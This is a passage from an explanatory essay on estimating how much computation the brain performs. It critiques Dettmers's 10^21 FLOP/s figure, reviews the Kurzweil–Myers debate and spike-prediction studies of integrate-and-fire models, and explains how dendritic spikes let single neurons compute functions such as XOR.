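The time steps are also inconsistent. Dettmers starts from the 80 to 200 ms that people need to recognise an object consciously and reliably. That is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video at 30 frames a second, so he settles on five time steps. But the formula runs at 200 steps a second, so five steps last only 25 ms. Running it at 30 steps a second would reduce the total to 1.6 × 10^20. Keeping 200 steps a second and lengthening both filters to cover five video frames would raise it to about 5 × 10^22. Recognition time is also a questionable measure of how long one neuron retains its inputs, because it includes the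 time signals take to pass through many neurons in succession.

### Adding instead of multiplying

The most damaging question came from a reader named Herbert, who asked why one would multiply the synapses by the branches at all. A synapse sits on one branch and directly changes the voltage only there. Any effect it has elsewhere in the neuron has to travel through the dendrites.

A simulation can therefore first add each synapse's input to its branch, then update each branch from its own voltage and those of its neighbours. A distant branch is affected by the voltage that reaches it, so the simulation doesn't need to record which of thousands of synapses produced that voltage. Compartmental models already work this way. For Dettmers's neuron, the count is 10,000 plus 250, instead of 10,000 times 250.

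The simulation also doesn't need a separate calculation for each of the 25 pairwise combinations of past moments. As in the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the present voltage already includes what remains of past inputs. The simulation can keep one such voltage for each branch, plus another variable for any process that fades at a different speed. A few such variables would add a few operations per branch.

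The formula also includes computation for synapses that have received no spike. At 200 steps a second, each step lasts 5 ms, and in most steps no spike arrives at a given synapse. If one arrived in every tenth step, which is a generous assumption, the synapses would need 1,000 additions per step instead of 10,000. The branches would still need their 250 updates.

The table applies these changes one after another and leaves the rest of Dettmers's assumptions alone.

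| Calculation | Operations per neuron per step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Dettmers's product | 62.5 million | 1.075 × 10^21 |
| Add synapses and branches | 256,250 | 4.4 × 10^18 |
| Keep a running state | 10,250 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| Skip silent synapses | 1,250 | 2.2 × 10^16 |

The result is 50,000 times lower than the original and close to Kurzweil's own product of 2 × 10^16. The match is partly luck, because one spike in every tenth step is 20 spikes a second, still far above the average of 0.1 to 1 that Carlsmith uses. At Carlsmith's rates, the total falls to between 4.4 × 10^15 and 5.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and most of it comes from updating the branches.

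These lower totals count against 10^21, but they aren't estimates of the brain's computation. They keep Dettmers's allowance of one operation per branch per time step, which is surely too small, since even a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs about five. They also keep his assumptions of a large neuron and a coarse time step. A proper estimate would need to establish how many branches matter and how much arithmetic each one needs. Still, Dettmers's own description of a neuron, in which charge enters at synapses and spreads through branches, requires far fewer than 10^21 operations a second.

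The multiplication would be justified if every synapse affected every branch separately, rather than through the voltages in between, but the post gives no evidence of this. The comparison with convolutional networks does not justify it either. A convolutional network's computation is the size of the input times the size of the filter because the network slides the filter across the input and calculates a new result at each position. A reader named Rick objected that a neuron in the visual cortex deals with one part of the visual field, while other neurons deal with the rest. Such a neuron applies its filter once, which takes roughly one multiplication per weight.

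### Dettmers's answers

Dettmers answered many of these comments and conceded a good deal. He agreed with Rick that a single filter was the best interpretation and said this would change his estimate. Herbert had asked whether a neuron performs a convolution. Dettmers first replied that the computation for a convolution is the product of all its dimensions, which is correct but doesn't answer the question. When Herbert pressed him, he admitted that "this is problematic in my model". He defended the approximation as the only way he could see to fit neurons, deep learning and digital computers, which work in discrete steps, into a single model. But compartmental models also run in discrete steps on digital computers, and they don't multiply synapses by branches.

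Muranushi suggested a smaller correction. If the simulation filters over time first, stores the results and then filters across the branches, some of the factors add instead of multiplying. His version gives 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 25 times less than the original. Another reader replied that this works only when the filter separates into independent parts. Dettmers promised to update the mathematics, but the post still gives 1.075 × 10^21, and in 2021 he said he stood by it.

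One reason for his confidence is the number of mechanisms he left out. The post's list includes these:

- signals that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites;
- processing in axon terminals and in dendritic spines, the tiny knobs on which many synapses sit;
- the shape of the dendritic tree;
- electrical synapses, and synapses that connect axons to other axons or to cell bodies;
- changes in proteins and gene activity that neurotransmitters or voltages set off;
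- glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

Dettmers also left out learning, because nobody knows how the brain does it. These omissions would make his figure a lower bound if the rest of his calculation were sound, but the unnecessary multiplication may inflate the figure by more than the omissions reduce it. He gives a size for only one omission, the backward signals, which he says may almost double the total. Doubling the corrected figure of 2.2 × 10^16 still leaves it about 25,000 times below his estimate.

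A reader named Anton objected more generally that the computation needed to simulate a transistor in enormous detail has nothing to do with how much computing the transistor does. Multiplying that computation by the number of transistors in a processor would give an absurd figure for the processor's power. Dettmers called this "quite right", but added that apparently useless activity might still help a brain or an artificial network find useful answers, so a model that includes a lot of computation could still be reasonable. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence about which activity helps, and the formula counts all activity.

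Energy use provides another check, because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit. The reader Dirk Bruere calculated that this would limit the brain to about 10^22 operations a second, and probably several orders of magnitude fewer. At 20 watts, a brain performing Dettmers's 10^21 operations a second could use only about six times the minimum for erasing one bit on each operation, whereas a digital floating-point operation handles numbers many bits long. This makes it hard to believe Dettmers's stronger statement that the brain itself operates at that speed, though a simulation of it could still need 10^21 FLOP/s, since an inefficient simulation can do far more work than the thing it simulates.

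Dettmers also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the formula. Because brains use so much energy, he says, evolution must have optimised them thoroughly, so it would be naive to expect engineers to match them with much less computation. He is challenging Kurzweil's functional simulation, which is supposed to reproduce the brain's abilities without its inner workings. The argument has some force, but evolution optimised brains for living cells on a limited supply of food, and a design that saves energy in cells may not save arithmetic on a computer.

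### Myers and the size of the genome

Myers and Kurzweil disagreed about how complicated the brain's design is, and neither discussed operations per second. In 2010 the press reported that Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain within a decade. Kurzweil had argued that the brain's design is in the genome, whose three billion base pairs hold about 800 million bytes. He estimated that this could be compressed to 50 million bytes, that about half of those describe the brain, and that 25 million bytes amount to roughly a million lines of code.

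Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the design is not in the genome at all. The genome supplies molecular tools and rules for using them, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and with their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would compress to about 12 bytes. Biologists had to find out by experiment how RHEB affects other proteins, because they could not have worked out what it does from its sequence.

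Kurzweil answered that Myers had misread him. He had said two decades, not one, and he had never proposed to reconstruct a brain from its genome. He argued that the genome only sets a limit on how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He added that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times.

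In his second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) compared this to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that all the software that runs on it must be simple. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements but said that each neuron is unique and the differences matter. He also complained that Kurzweil had never measured how much scientists already know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how fast they are learning it, all of which are needed to predict a date from "exponential" progress.

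The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), sided mostly with Myers. He wrote that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment, because the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself and the language areas need language. But he agreed with Kurzweil that some technologies improve exponentially. He gave speech recognition as a counterexample because he saw diminishing returns there, though it improved enormously in the following decade. He also expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain eventually.

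Myers and Novella have the stronger argument about development, but the length of a design doesn't determine how much computation is needed to run it. A ten-line program can take far longer to run than a million-line one. Whether describing the brain takes a million lines or a trillion therefore has no bearing on whether Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 is right.

Myers's argument about proteins could challenge the operation count if a simulation had to track the proteins' reactions from moment to moment. Myers doesn't calculate how many operations that would take, though the philosopher Paul Thagard had already made an estimate based on the number of proteins in the brain.

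### Allen, Greaves and the "complexity brake"

Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a broader case in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. The title plays on that of Kurzweil's 2005 book, and the "singularity" is the point at which machines surpass human abilities, which Kurzweil expected by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they start from the premise that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. That software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought scientists were unlikely to gain the necessary understanding by 2045, because science would have to speed up enormously.

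Some critics expected progress in understanding the brain to slow down. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their idea of a "complexity brake", which is that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons and the harder the brain becomes to understand.

This objection applies to Kurzweil's dates. His figure could be correct even if a computer of 10^16 FLOP/s existed for decades before anyone knew what to run on it. Variation among neurons doesn't necessarily raise the figure either. Izhikevich's model takes 13 operations per simulated millisecond whatever the values of its four parameters, so a million different neurons take as much arithmetic as a million identical ones, though they need more memory and far more measurement. The count would rise if the variation included processes that the model's equations leave out.

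Ignorance about the brain makes any estimate of its computation less certain, but it is not in itself a reason to raise the estimate. Neurons may turn out to do things that no present model includes, which would raise it, or scientists may find that much of what neurons do can be reproduced with simpler computations, which would lower it.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, since the article cited only a 2001 essay. He also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he says researchers need to understand in detail how individual types of neurons work, and then how the brain's functional modules connect. What they learn can guide the design of intelligent systems. This answers the charge that he ignores understanding,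 but it doesn't show that the understanding will arrive on his schedule. His plan also depends on learning what individual neurons do and which parts of their behavior a simpler model can safely leave out.

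## Can an integrate-and-fire model predict when a real neuron fires?

Researchers can test what a simpler model can safely leave out by giving the model and a living neuron the same input and comparing their spikes. The plain leaky integrate-and-fire neuron does moderately well in some of these tests and badly in others. Versions with a few extra variables predict most of the spikes that any model could predict, and they need only two or three times as much arithmetic. But most of the tests feed the input directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites.

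### Average firing rates

A neuron's average firing rate is easier to predict than its individual spikes. In *Neocortical Pyramidal Cells Respond as Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, Rauch, La Camera and colleagues (2003) studied the firing rates of layer 5 pyramidal cells in slices of rat cortex. They injected a randomly fluctuating current into the cell body for up to ten seconds at a time, to imitate the combined irregular input from thousands of synapses in a living brain. They varied the current's average and the size of its fluctuations, measured the firing rate for each combination, and fitted two kinds of integrate-and-fire model to the results.

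To fit the data, they had to add a current that depends on the neuron's own firing rate, mainly to represent adaptation. They concluded that, with this current, the model adequately describes a cortical cell's average rate as long as the statistics of the input stay constant. They excluded cells that did not respond consistently for at least 40 minutes. They also discarded the first half-second to two seconds of each response, while the cell was still adjusting, so the result doesn't cover a neuron's reaction to a sudden change.

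### Scoring individual spikes

Predicting the moment of each spike is a stricter test. Naud and Gerstner (2012) describe the usual procedure in *Can We Predict Every Spike?*. An experimenter injects the same fluctuating current into a neuron several times and records the spikes. Modellers fit their model to the current and spikes from the first part of the recording, then predict the spikes in the rest from the current alone.

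The score depends on how many of the model's spikes fall within a few milliseconds of a real one, often 4 ms. Some would do so by luck, so the formula subtracts the number expected from a model that fires at random at the same average rate:

Γ = (N_coinc − N_chance) / [½ (N_neuron + N_model) × (1 − N_chance/N_neuron)]

N_coinc is the number of matching spikes, N_chance is the number of matches expected by chance, and N_neuron and N_model are the total spikes from the neuron and the model. A perfect match gives 1, and random firing gives about 0.

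Suppose a neuron and a model each fire 100 times in 10 seconds, and 60 of the spikes match. Random firing would produce about 8 matches, so the model's score is Γ = (60 − 8)/(100 × 0.92), or 0.57. A real neuron doesn't respond to the same input in exactly the same way each time, so researchers also score its responses against one another and divide the model's score by the result. If the neuron's responses score 0.75 against one another, the model's scaled score is about 75 per cent. This is roughly the share of the *predictable* spikes that the model predicts, and it can be well above the share of all spikes that the model predicts.

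A neuron fires at nearly the same moments each time it receives the same strongly fluctuating current. If the current is nearly constant, the neuron fires regularly but its spike times differ between repetitions, so a model can at best predict the firing rate.

### The spike-prediction competitions

Researchers at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland, turned this procedure into a competition in 2007. *A benchmark test for a quantitative assessment of simple neuron models* (Jolivet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2008) reports the results for one pyramidal neuron from a rat, counting a predicted spike as a match if it fell within 2 ms of a real one. The winning entry, whose threshold rose after each spike, scored 72 per cent after scaling. The organisers also ran their own adaptive exponential model for comparison, and it scored 82 per cent.

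One entry used no neuron model. It found the supplied recording with the most similar current and copied its spike times. It scored 66 per cent overall, and 84 per cent on the recordings in which the neuron was reliable, as high as any of the models. Copying worked because the organisers had generated all the currents from the same random numbers and changed only the average and the size of the fluctuations, so the peaks came at the same moments. High scores on those recordings are therefore weak evidence that a model captures how the neuron works.

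The 2009 competition was larger, with 33 entries. In its main tasks, entrants had 38 seconds of recording to fit and had to predict the spikes in the next 22 (Gerstner and Naud, 2009, *How good are neuron models*). The winner predicted 59.6 per cent of the spike times of a pyramidal cell and 81.6 per cent of those of an interneuron, a cell that connects neurons locally and usually inhibits them. Naud and Gerstner later gave a scaled score of 76.2 per cent for the same model, so the 59.6 per cent is probably unscaled. The plain leaky integrate-and-fire neuron could score no more than 38 per cent on the same task.

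The winning model's voltage follows the usual leaky equation, but its threshold moves. Each spike raises the threshold by three amounts, which then fade with time constants of 10, 50 and 200 ms. *Impact of slow K+ currents on spike generation* gives the general form:

θ(t) = θ₀ + the sum, over all past spikes, of α₁e^(−s/10) + α₂e^(−s/50) + α₃e^(−s/200)

Here θ₀ is the resting threshold and s is the time in milliseconds since each spike. The winner took the membrane time constant from the recording and searched for the best values of the three α's. The model had fewer free parameters than any other in the competition.

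The moving threshold helps because it keeps a record of recent firing, which the plain model's reset erases. A fixed threshold can suit either weak or strong input, but the plain model then fires too much or too little when the input changes. *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition*, an account of the 2007 and 2008 rounds, concludes that the best models combined a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a second variable for a moving threshold, adaptation, or the recovery period after a spike.

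The winning model missed about a quarter of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, but scaled scores were near 100 per cent for the fast-firing type of interneuron. Gerstner and Naud's statement that simple threshold models with adaptation "can predict all the predictable spikes" in such tasks was therefore too strong for pyramidal cells, though closer to the truth for these interneurons.

The competition barely tested detailed models. Nobody submitted one by the deadline, perhaps because their many parameters are hard to set. One submitted late would have come third.

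### Results from hundreds of neurons

A model may win a competition on one or two cells because it happens to suit them. Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, fitted models to 645 neurons from mouse visual cortex, using recordings from the Allen Institute for Brain Science. They injected noisy currents at three strengths, fitted each model to one set, and tested it on another set generated with different random numbers. Their score is the share of the variation in spike timing that the model explains at a resolution of 10 ms, again relative to how well the neuron repeats its own response.

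They compared five generalised leaky integrate-and-fire (GLIF) models, GLIF1 to GLIF5. The table gives the median scores. The operation counts build on the five operations in the plain model's update line and assume 1 ms steps.

| Model | Added to the plain model | Operations per ms | All neurons | Inhibitory | Excitatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIF1 | only a short recovery period | about 5 | 70.2% | 74.7% | 68.0% |
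| GLIF2 | threshold that jumps at each spike; more realistic reset | about 7 | 67.7% | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| GLIF3 | two slow currents that follow each spike | about 9 | 72.4% | 80.7% | 67.5% |
| GLIF4 | the additions of GLIF2 and GLIF3 | about 11 | 75.9% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| GLIF5 | as GLIF4, plus a threshold that follows the voltage | about 15 | 77.6% | 84.1% | 74.8% |

Teeter and colleagues were surprised at how well the plain model did. Its score of 70 per cent is far above the 38 per cent from the 2009 competition, but the tests differed. Teeter's group used a wider window, tuned each model's threshold to the spike times, and excluded neurons for which a model explained less than 20 per cent of the variation in the data used for fitting. They warn that scores from different publications are hard to compare, because models do better when the input current varies more.

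Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. Adaptation doubled the score in the 2009 competition but added only about 7 percentage points in the GLIF study. The 7-point gain is still approximate, because only about 254 of the neurons had the recordings needed for GLIF2, GLIF4 and GLIF5.

The scores also depend on the type of cell. For inhibitory neurons that produce the protein parvalbumin, the plain model scored 93 per cent and GLIF4 scored 97. For some excitatory types, even GLIF5 scored only about 65 per cent. Most cortical neurons are excitatory, so the right-hand column is the best guide to the cortex as a whole.

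GLIF2 did worse than the plain model even though it has more parameters. The researchers fitted most of those parameters to the neuron's voltage and only the baseline threshold to its spike times, and a model that followed the voltage better did not always predict the spikes better. Detailed models have the same problem. Researchers fitted compartmental models of neurons in the same database to other features of the recordings, and these models scored 65.1 per cent with passive dendrites and 69.3 per cent with active ones, no better than the plain integrate-and-fire neuron. According to *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types*, the models with the smallest fitting errors usually predicted spikes under noisy current better, but there were clear exceptions in both directions. These scores show that detailed models are hard to fit, but they don't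 prove that the detail is irrelevant.

Pozzorini, Mensi and colleagues (2015), in *Automated High-Throughput Characterization of Single Neurons by Means of Simplified Spiking Models*, used a more flexible model on ten layer 5 pyramidal cells from mice. The model has a moving threshold and a current that follows each spike, both with shapes estimated from the data, and it fires with a probability that rises as the voltage approaches the threshold. After 100 seconds of training data, it scored 79 per cent at a precision of 4 ms. The 2009 winner scored 76 per cent, so simple models fitted in quite different ways seem to reach similar scores on this type of cell.

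### The computation that adaptation adds

A simulation of the 2009 winner can store the three parts of the threshold as three numbers instead of adding up the effects of all past spikes at every step. At each step, it multiplies each number by a constant to make it fade, then adds all three to the resting threshold. That takes six more operations per step, for a total of 11. The extra additions when the neuron fires are too rare to matter.

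With steps of 1 ms, the winning model therefore needs about 11,000 FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 5,000 for the plain model. For 86 billion neurons, that is 9.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the winning model and 4.3 × 10^14 for the plain one. The same number of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would need about 10^17 FLOP/s by Izhikevich's count. Steps of 0.1 ms would multiply the two lower figures by ten.

Pozzorini's model needs somewhat more computation. At every step it evaluates an exponential function, which Izhikevich counted as ten operations, to get the probability of firing. Its adaptation also lasts for seconds, so it needs more variables that decay over time. If a handful of exponentials can approximate the measured curves, the total is still only a few dozen operations per step.

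If someone accepts the integrate-and-fire approach but objects that the plain version predicts spikes badly, their objection therefore justifies doubling or tripling the part of the estimate that covers neuron updates, but not multiplying it by a thousand.

### Input that bypasses the dendrites

A more serious objection is that the test bypasses the dendrites by injecting current through an electrode in the cell body. Most of a pyramidal cell's excitatory synapses are on its dendrites, which combine the inputs before they reach the cell body. The test therefore shows how well a model turns an already combined current into spikes, but not whether simply adding up the synaptic inputs would have produced the right current.

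Pozzorini and colleagues also tested their point neuron model on a detailed computer simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, which had branching, active dendrites that could produce their own spikes. When they injected current into the simulated cell body, the model scored 80 per cent, almost the same as on living cells. Since the point neuron has no dendrites, a high score on such a test reveals little about the dendrites of the cell being tested.

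Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner (2014), in *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites*, tested the dendrites more directly. They placed one electrode in the cell body of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell and another 600 to 700 micrometres away in its apical dendrite, the long trunk that rises towards the surface of the cortex, and injected a separate fluctuating current into each site. Their model had one compartment for the cell body and one for the dendrite, and the second could produce a dendritic spike.

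The neuron's own responses scored 68 per cent when compared with one another, and the model scored 50 per cent, which gives it a scaled score of 72 per cent. A version that treated the dendrite as a passive filter scored 36 per cent, or 53 per cent after scaling. In this experiment, leaving out dendritic spikes lost about a quarter of the predictive power. But the better model needed only one extra compartment with a few variables, rather than thousands of compartments.

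The input was still much simpler than what a neuron naturally receives, because it came from one electrode in the trunk instead of thousands of synapses scattered over the branches. The researchers note that this electrode probably doesn't set off the type of dendritic spike that occurs in the finest branches at the top of the cell. They also selected seven consecutive repetitions out of twenty because the neuron was especially reliable in them.

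Simulations suggest that those smaller events matter too. In a detailed model neuron from *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, dendritic spikes caused only small bumps in the voltage at the cell body. But a program that tried to predict the neuron's spikes from that voltage did much better when the dendritic spikes were present than when the researchers blocked them.

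Another weakness is the use of brain slices. Teeter and colleagues point out that their recordings don't include two effects found in living animals: synapses sometimes fail to transmit, and chemical signals alter how neurons respond. Some tests have come closer to natural conditions. In the 2008 competition, the experimenters imitated the opening and closing of synaptic channels instead of injecting a fixed current, and the best scaled score rose to 91.4 per cent.

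The 2009 competition also included a neuron recorded in a living animal, in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. A threshold model predicted 90.5 per cent of this neuron's activity from the spikes that reached it from the retina. The input arrived through real synapses, but the prediction used only a single retinal cell as input. A relay neuron that one cell can largely control is much easier to predict than a cortical neuron with 10,000 synapses.

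### How accurate does a model need to be?

Even a perfect test couldn't show whether a score of 80 per cent is good enough, because nobody knows how precisely the brain uses the timing of its spikes. In the classical view, a neuron signals by its firing rate, and other neurons respond to the number of spikes in a window of, for example, 100 ms. If that is right, the findings of Rauch and colleagues on average rates matter more than any spike-timing score, and a model that fires 10 ms late is almost as good as one that fires on time.

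There is good evidence that spike timing matters in at least some parts of the nervous system. Naud and Gerstner cite experiments in which the exact timing of spikes from touch sensors in the skin carried information about the strength and direction of a force, and others in which the timing of visual neurons' spikes carried information about movement. These examples come from the senses, where outside events set the timing, and they may not be typical of the rest of the brain. In 2008, Jolivet and colleagues described the choice between rates and timing as unresolved. Ten years later, Teeter and colleagues wrote that the precision needed in network models was still unknown.

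*Active dendrites enable robust spiking computations despite timing jitter* (Burger, Rule and O'Leary, 2026) suggests one way that neurons could cope with imprecise timing. A dendritic spike can last for tens of milliseconds, about ten times as long as a spike in the axon. In their model, this lets a dendrite hold on to one input until others arrive, so the neuron can combine inputs that are not synchronised. A network of such neurons could tolerate timing errors that a 4 ms test would count as misses, but this tolerance comes from dendrites, which an integrate-and-fire point neuron doesn't have.

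It is also unclear how many wrong or missing spikes a task can tolerate. Real neurons, at least in slices, fail to repeat many of their spikes when given the same input again, so the brain can presumably cope with a good deal of error. But this random variation tends to average out over many cells and repetitions, while a model that leaves out a mechanism may make the same mistake every time it gets the same input.

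The score also gives every spike equal weight, though some may matter more than others. Naud and colleagues explain that in layer 5 pyramidal cells, a rapid burst of spikes can signal that input has reached the cell body and the apical dendrite at the same time. A model that predicted most of the isolated spikes but missed the bursts would lose that signal and could still score well.

A low score doesn't show that a model is inadequate either. A task-performance estimate doesn't require a network to copy the brain's spikes, so neurons that fire at quite different times from real ones might be good enough. An emulation estimate requires more, because the model has to produce the right spikes through the right mechanisms. Gerstner and Naud acknowledge that threshold models can't predict how a neuron responds to a change in temperature, a change in its chemical surroundings, or a drug that alters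 its ion channels, whereas Hodgkin-Huxley-type models can. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want tests of emulations to check whether the model reproduces an animal's behavior and its responses to controlled interference, as well as whether it predicts activity.

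## What can dendrites do that an integrate-and-fire neuron cannot?

An integrate-and-fire model does not represent where on the cell an input arrives. In a real neuron, two inputs that arrive together on one branch of a dendrite may set off a dendritic spike even when the same inputs on separate branches would not. The dendritic spike can affect whether the cell fires once, fires a burst or stays silent. Experiments on brain slices leave little doubt that dendrites can do this, but it is much less clear how often they do it in living animals.

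### How dendritic spikes arise

Neuroscientists traditionally regarded dendrites as passive cables, according to the review *Local processors* (2026). On this view, inputs simply add up on their way to the cell body, and distant ones count for less because their signals fade. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues found in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020) that a steady voltage falls to 37 per cent of its size with every 195 micrometres it travels towards the cell body. At that rate, an input 600 micrometres away would arrive at about 5 per cent of its size. *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (2026) reports strong fading in living mice too.

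A point neuron can largely account for fading by giving distant synapses smaller weights. It is harder for it to represent channels in the dendrites that open when the voltage rises. If enough of these channels open, they raise the voltage further and open more channels, as in an ordinary spike, which produces a dendritic spike. Researchers distinguish three main kinds of dendritic spike by the channel responsible.

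Sodium spikes use the same type of channel as the spike in the axon and last only a few milliseconds. Synaptic input can start them in a dendrite before the cell body fires, as the review *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* explains. Calcium spikes usually last longer. In layer 5 pyramidal cells they arise near the point where the apical dendrite first divides, according to *Dendritic compartment-specific spine formation in layer 5 neurons underlies cortical circuit maturation* (2026).

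NMDA spikes depend on a receptor with an unusual property. The NMDA receptor is an ionotropic receptor, meaning that it is itself an ion channel, and it responds to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter. But near the resting voltage, magnesium ions block its pore. It passes much current only if glutamate has bound to it *and* the local voltage has already risen. An NMDA spike therefore develops in steps:

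1. Several neighbouring synapses release glutamate at about the same time.
2. A faster type of glutamate receptor, the AMPA receptor, opens at once and raises the voltage of the branch.
3. The higher voltage drives magnesium out of some of the NMDA receptors, and current flows through them.
4. That current raises the voltage further, which unblocks more receptors.
5. The voltage stays high while enough glutamate remains bound, and then collapses.

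Inputs clustered on one branch can have more effect than scattered ones because the conductance of NMDA receptors increases with voltage. In the equation that Gidon and colleagues use for the magnesium block, the conductance of a receptor near rest doubles with about every 9 mV rise in voltage. Suppose each synaptic event raises the voltage of its own branch by 5 mV and hardly affects the others. Six events on six branches increase the conductance of the receptors there by about half. Six events on one branch raise its voltage by up to 30 mV, and a 30 mV rise increases the conductance nearly tenfold.

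Experiments show the expected jump. *NMDA spikes mediate amplification of inputs in the rat piriform cortex* describes recordings from 48 cells in a region that processes smell. The response at the cell body grew in proportion to the stimulus until it reached about 14 mV. A stronger stimulus then triggered a dendritic spike of about 27 mV. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors abolished the jump. At a stimulus just above the threshold, the drug reduced the response's height by 56 per cent and its area, which also depends on how long the response lasts, by 88 per cent.

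Stronger stimulation can produce an even longer event. In *Extrasynaptic Glutamate Receptor Activation as Cellular Bases for Dynamic Range Compression*, two electrical shocks near a dendrite of a layer 5 cell produced an NMDA spike in 19 of 20 dendrites. Five shocks produced a plateau in only 7 of 19 dendrites, but it held the voltage up for about 260 ms. In a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a time constant of 20 ms, less than 1 per cent of an input's effect remains after 100 ms, so a plateau can preserve the effect of an input for much longer than the plain model can.

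### When a spike travels backwards

A spike that starts near the cell body also travels back into the dendrites. In layer 5 cells, this lets input near the cell body change the effect of input to the apical dendrite, hundreds of micrometres away. Matthew Larkum and his colleagues worked out the mechanism in brain slices, and *Modeling the calcium spike as a threshold triggered fixed waveform* summarises their results.

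Input to the far part of the apical dendrite has little effect at the cell body if it arrives alone, because it fades on the way. But if the cell has just fired, its spike travels back up the dendrite and adds to the voltage from that input, and together they can set off a calcium spike. The calcium spike spreads down to the cell body and makes it fire several more times. The input and the cell's first spike have to occur within about 20 to 30 ms of each other. With the best timing, the input needs to be only half as strong to set off a calcium spike as it would on its own.

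A burst can therefore signal input in both places at once. In a plain integrate-and-fire neuron, however, the reset after a spike makes the next input less likely to fire the cell, and adaptation lowers the chance further. The two-compartment model of Naud and colleagues can capture the interaction because it gives the dendrite its own voltage.

Inhibition can also act on a particular part of a dendrite. Larkum's group found that a current lowering the voltage in the lower part of the apical dendrite can stop a calcium spike from making the cell body fire. In a point neuron, the same current would only subtract from the neuron's total input.

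### Two things that one threshold cannot compute

A neuron with dendritic spikes can compute some logical functions that a point neuron cannot. Suppose a neuron has four inputs, A, B, C and D, and should fire for A with B or for C with D, but not for A with C or B with D. The neuron can do this if A and B are neighbours on one branch, C and D are neighbours on another, and each branch produces a dendritic spike only when both its inputs are active.

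A neuron that compares one weighted sum with a threshold θ cannot fire for the input pairs AB and CD while staying silent for AC and BD. To fire for the first two pairs, it needs w_A + w_B ≥ θ and w_C + w_D ≥ θ, so the four weights must add up to at least 2θ. To stay silent for the other two, it needs w_A + w_C < θ and w_B + w_D < θ, so the same four weights must add up to less than 2θ, which contradicts the first requirement.

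A better-known example is exclusive-or (XOR), where a neuron fires if either of two inputs is active but not if both are. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (2024) notes that perceptrons, the first artificial neural networks, could compute AND, OR and NOT but not XOR. To compute XOR, a perceptron would need a threshold above zero, or it would fire without input. Each input's weight would have to reach that threshold by itself, but the two weights together would have to fall short of it, which is impossible.

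A dendrite that responds most strongly to a *moderate* input can solve the problem. Gidon and colleagues found such dendrites in human tissue. Their response was largest when the input just reached threshold and then fell off roughly exponentially. Measuring the total input s in units of the threshold, one can write the response as

response = 0 if s < 1, and e^(−(s − 1)/0.39) if s ≥ 1

Here 0.39 is the average decay constant from their recordings. Let each active input contribute one unit, and let the cell body fire if the response exceeds 0.5.

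| Input X | Input Y | Total input | Dendrite's response | Does the cell fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.08 | no |

The second input turns the response off instead of adding to it. Three ordinary threshold neurons can also compute XOR if one detects either input, another detects both, and the third fires when the first is active and the second is not. The example therefore shows only that one real neuron may compute something that requires several point neurons.

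### The recordings from human tissue

Gidon and colleagues sliced brain tissue that surgeons had removed from 27 patients with epilepsy and three with tumours. They placed one electrode in a neuron's cell body and another in its apical dendrite, then injected current into the dendrite. The resulting dendritic spikes lasted about 4 ms. A drug that blocks calcium channels stopped them, but one that blocks sodium channels did not. Nobody had described calcium spikes of this kind in the cortex of other mammals.

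The dendritic spikes made the cell body fire in 17 of 37 cells. In one cell, currents of 260 and 275 picoamps into the dendrite made the cell body fire, but weaker and stronger currents did not. Only four of the 12 cells that the researchers could examine for this effect fired less as the dendritic current increased. The decay constant of 0.39 comes from 12 other dendrites, whose spikes did not make the cell body fire.

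The researchers demonstrated XOR in a compartmental model, not in a real human neuron. The model included the rising and falling dendritic response they had measured. In a version with the dendritic spikes close enough to affect the cell body, the cell fired 1.7 times a second when one group of synapses was active and 0.54 times a second when two were. This is a reduction of about two thirds, whereas a logical XOR would require complete silence. When they added inhibition far out in the dendrite, the rate rose again to 1.5 a second, because the inhibition brought the input back towards the level at which the dendrite responds best. More inhibition cannot increase firing in this way in a plain integrate-and-fire neuron.

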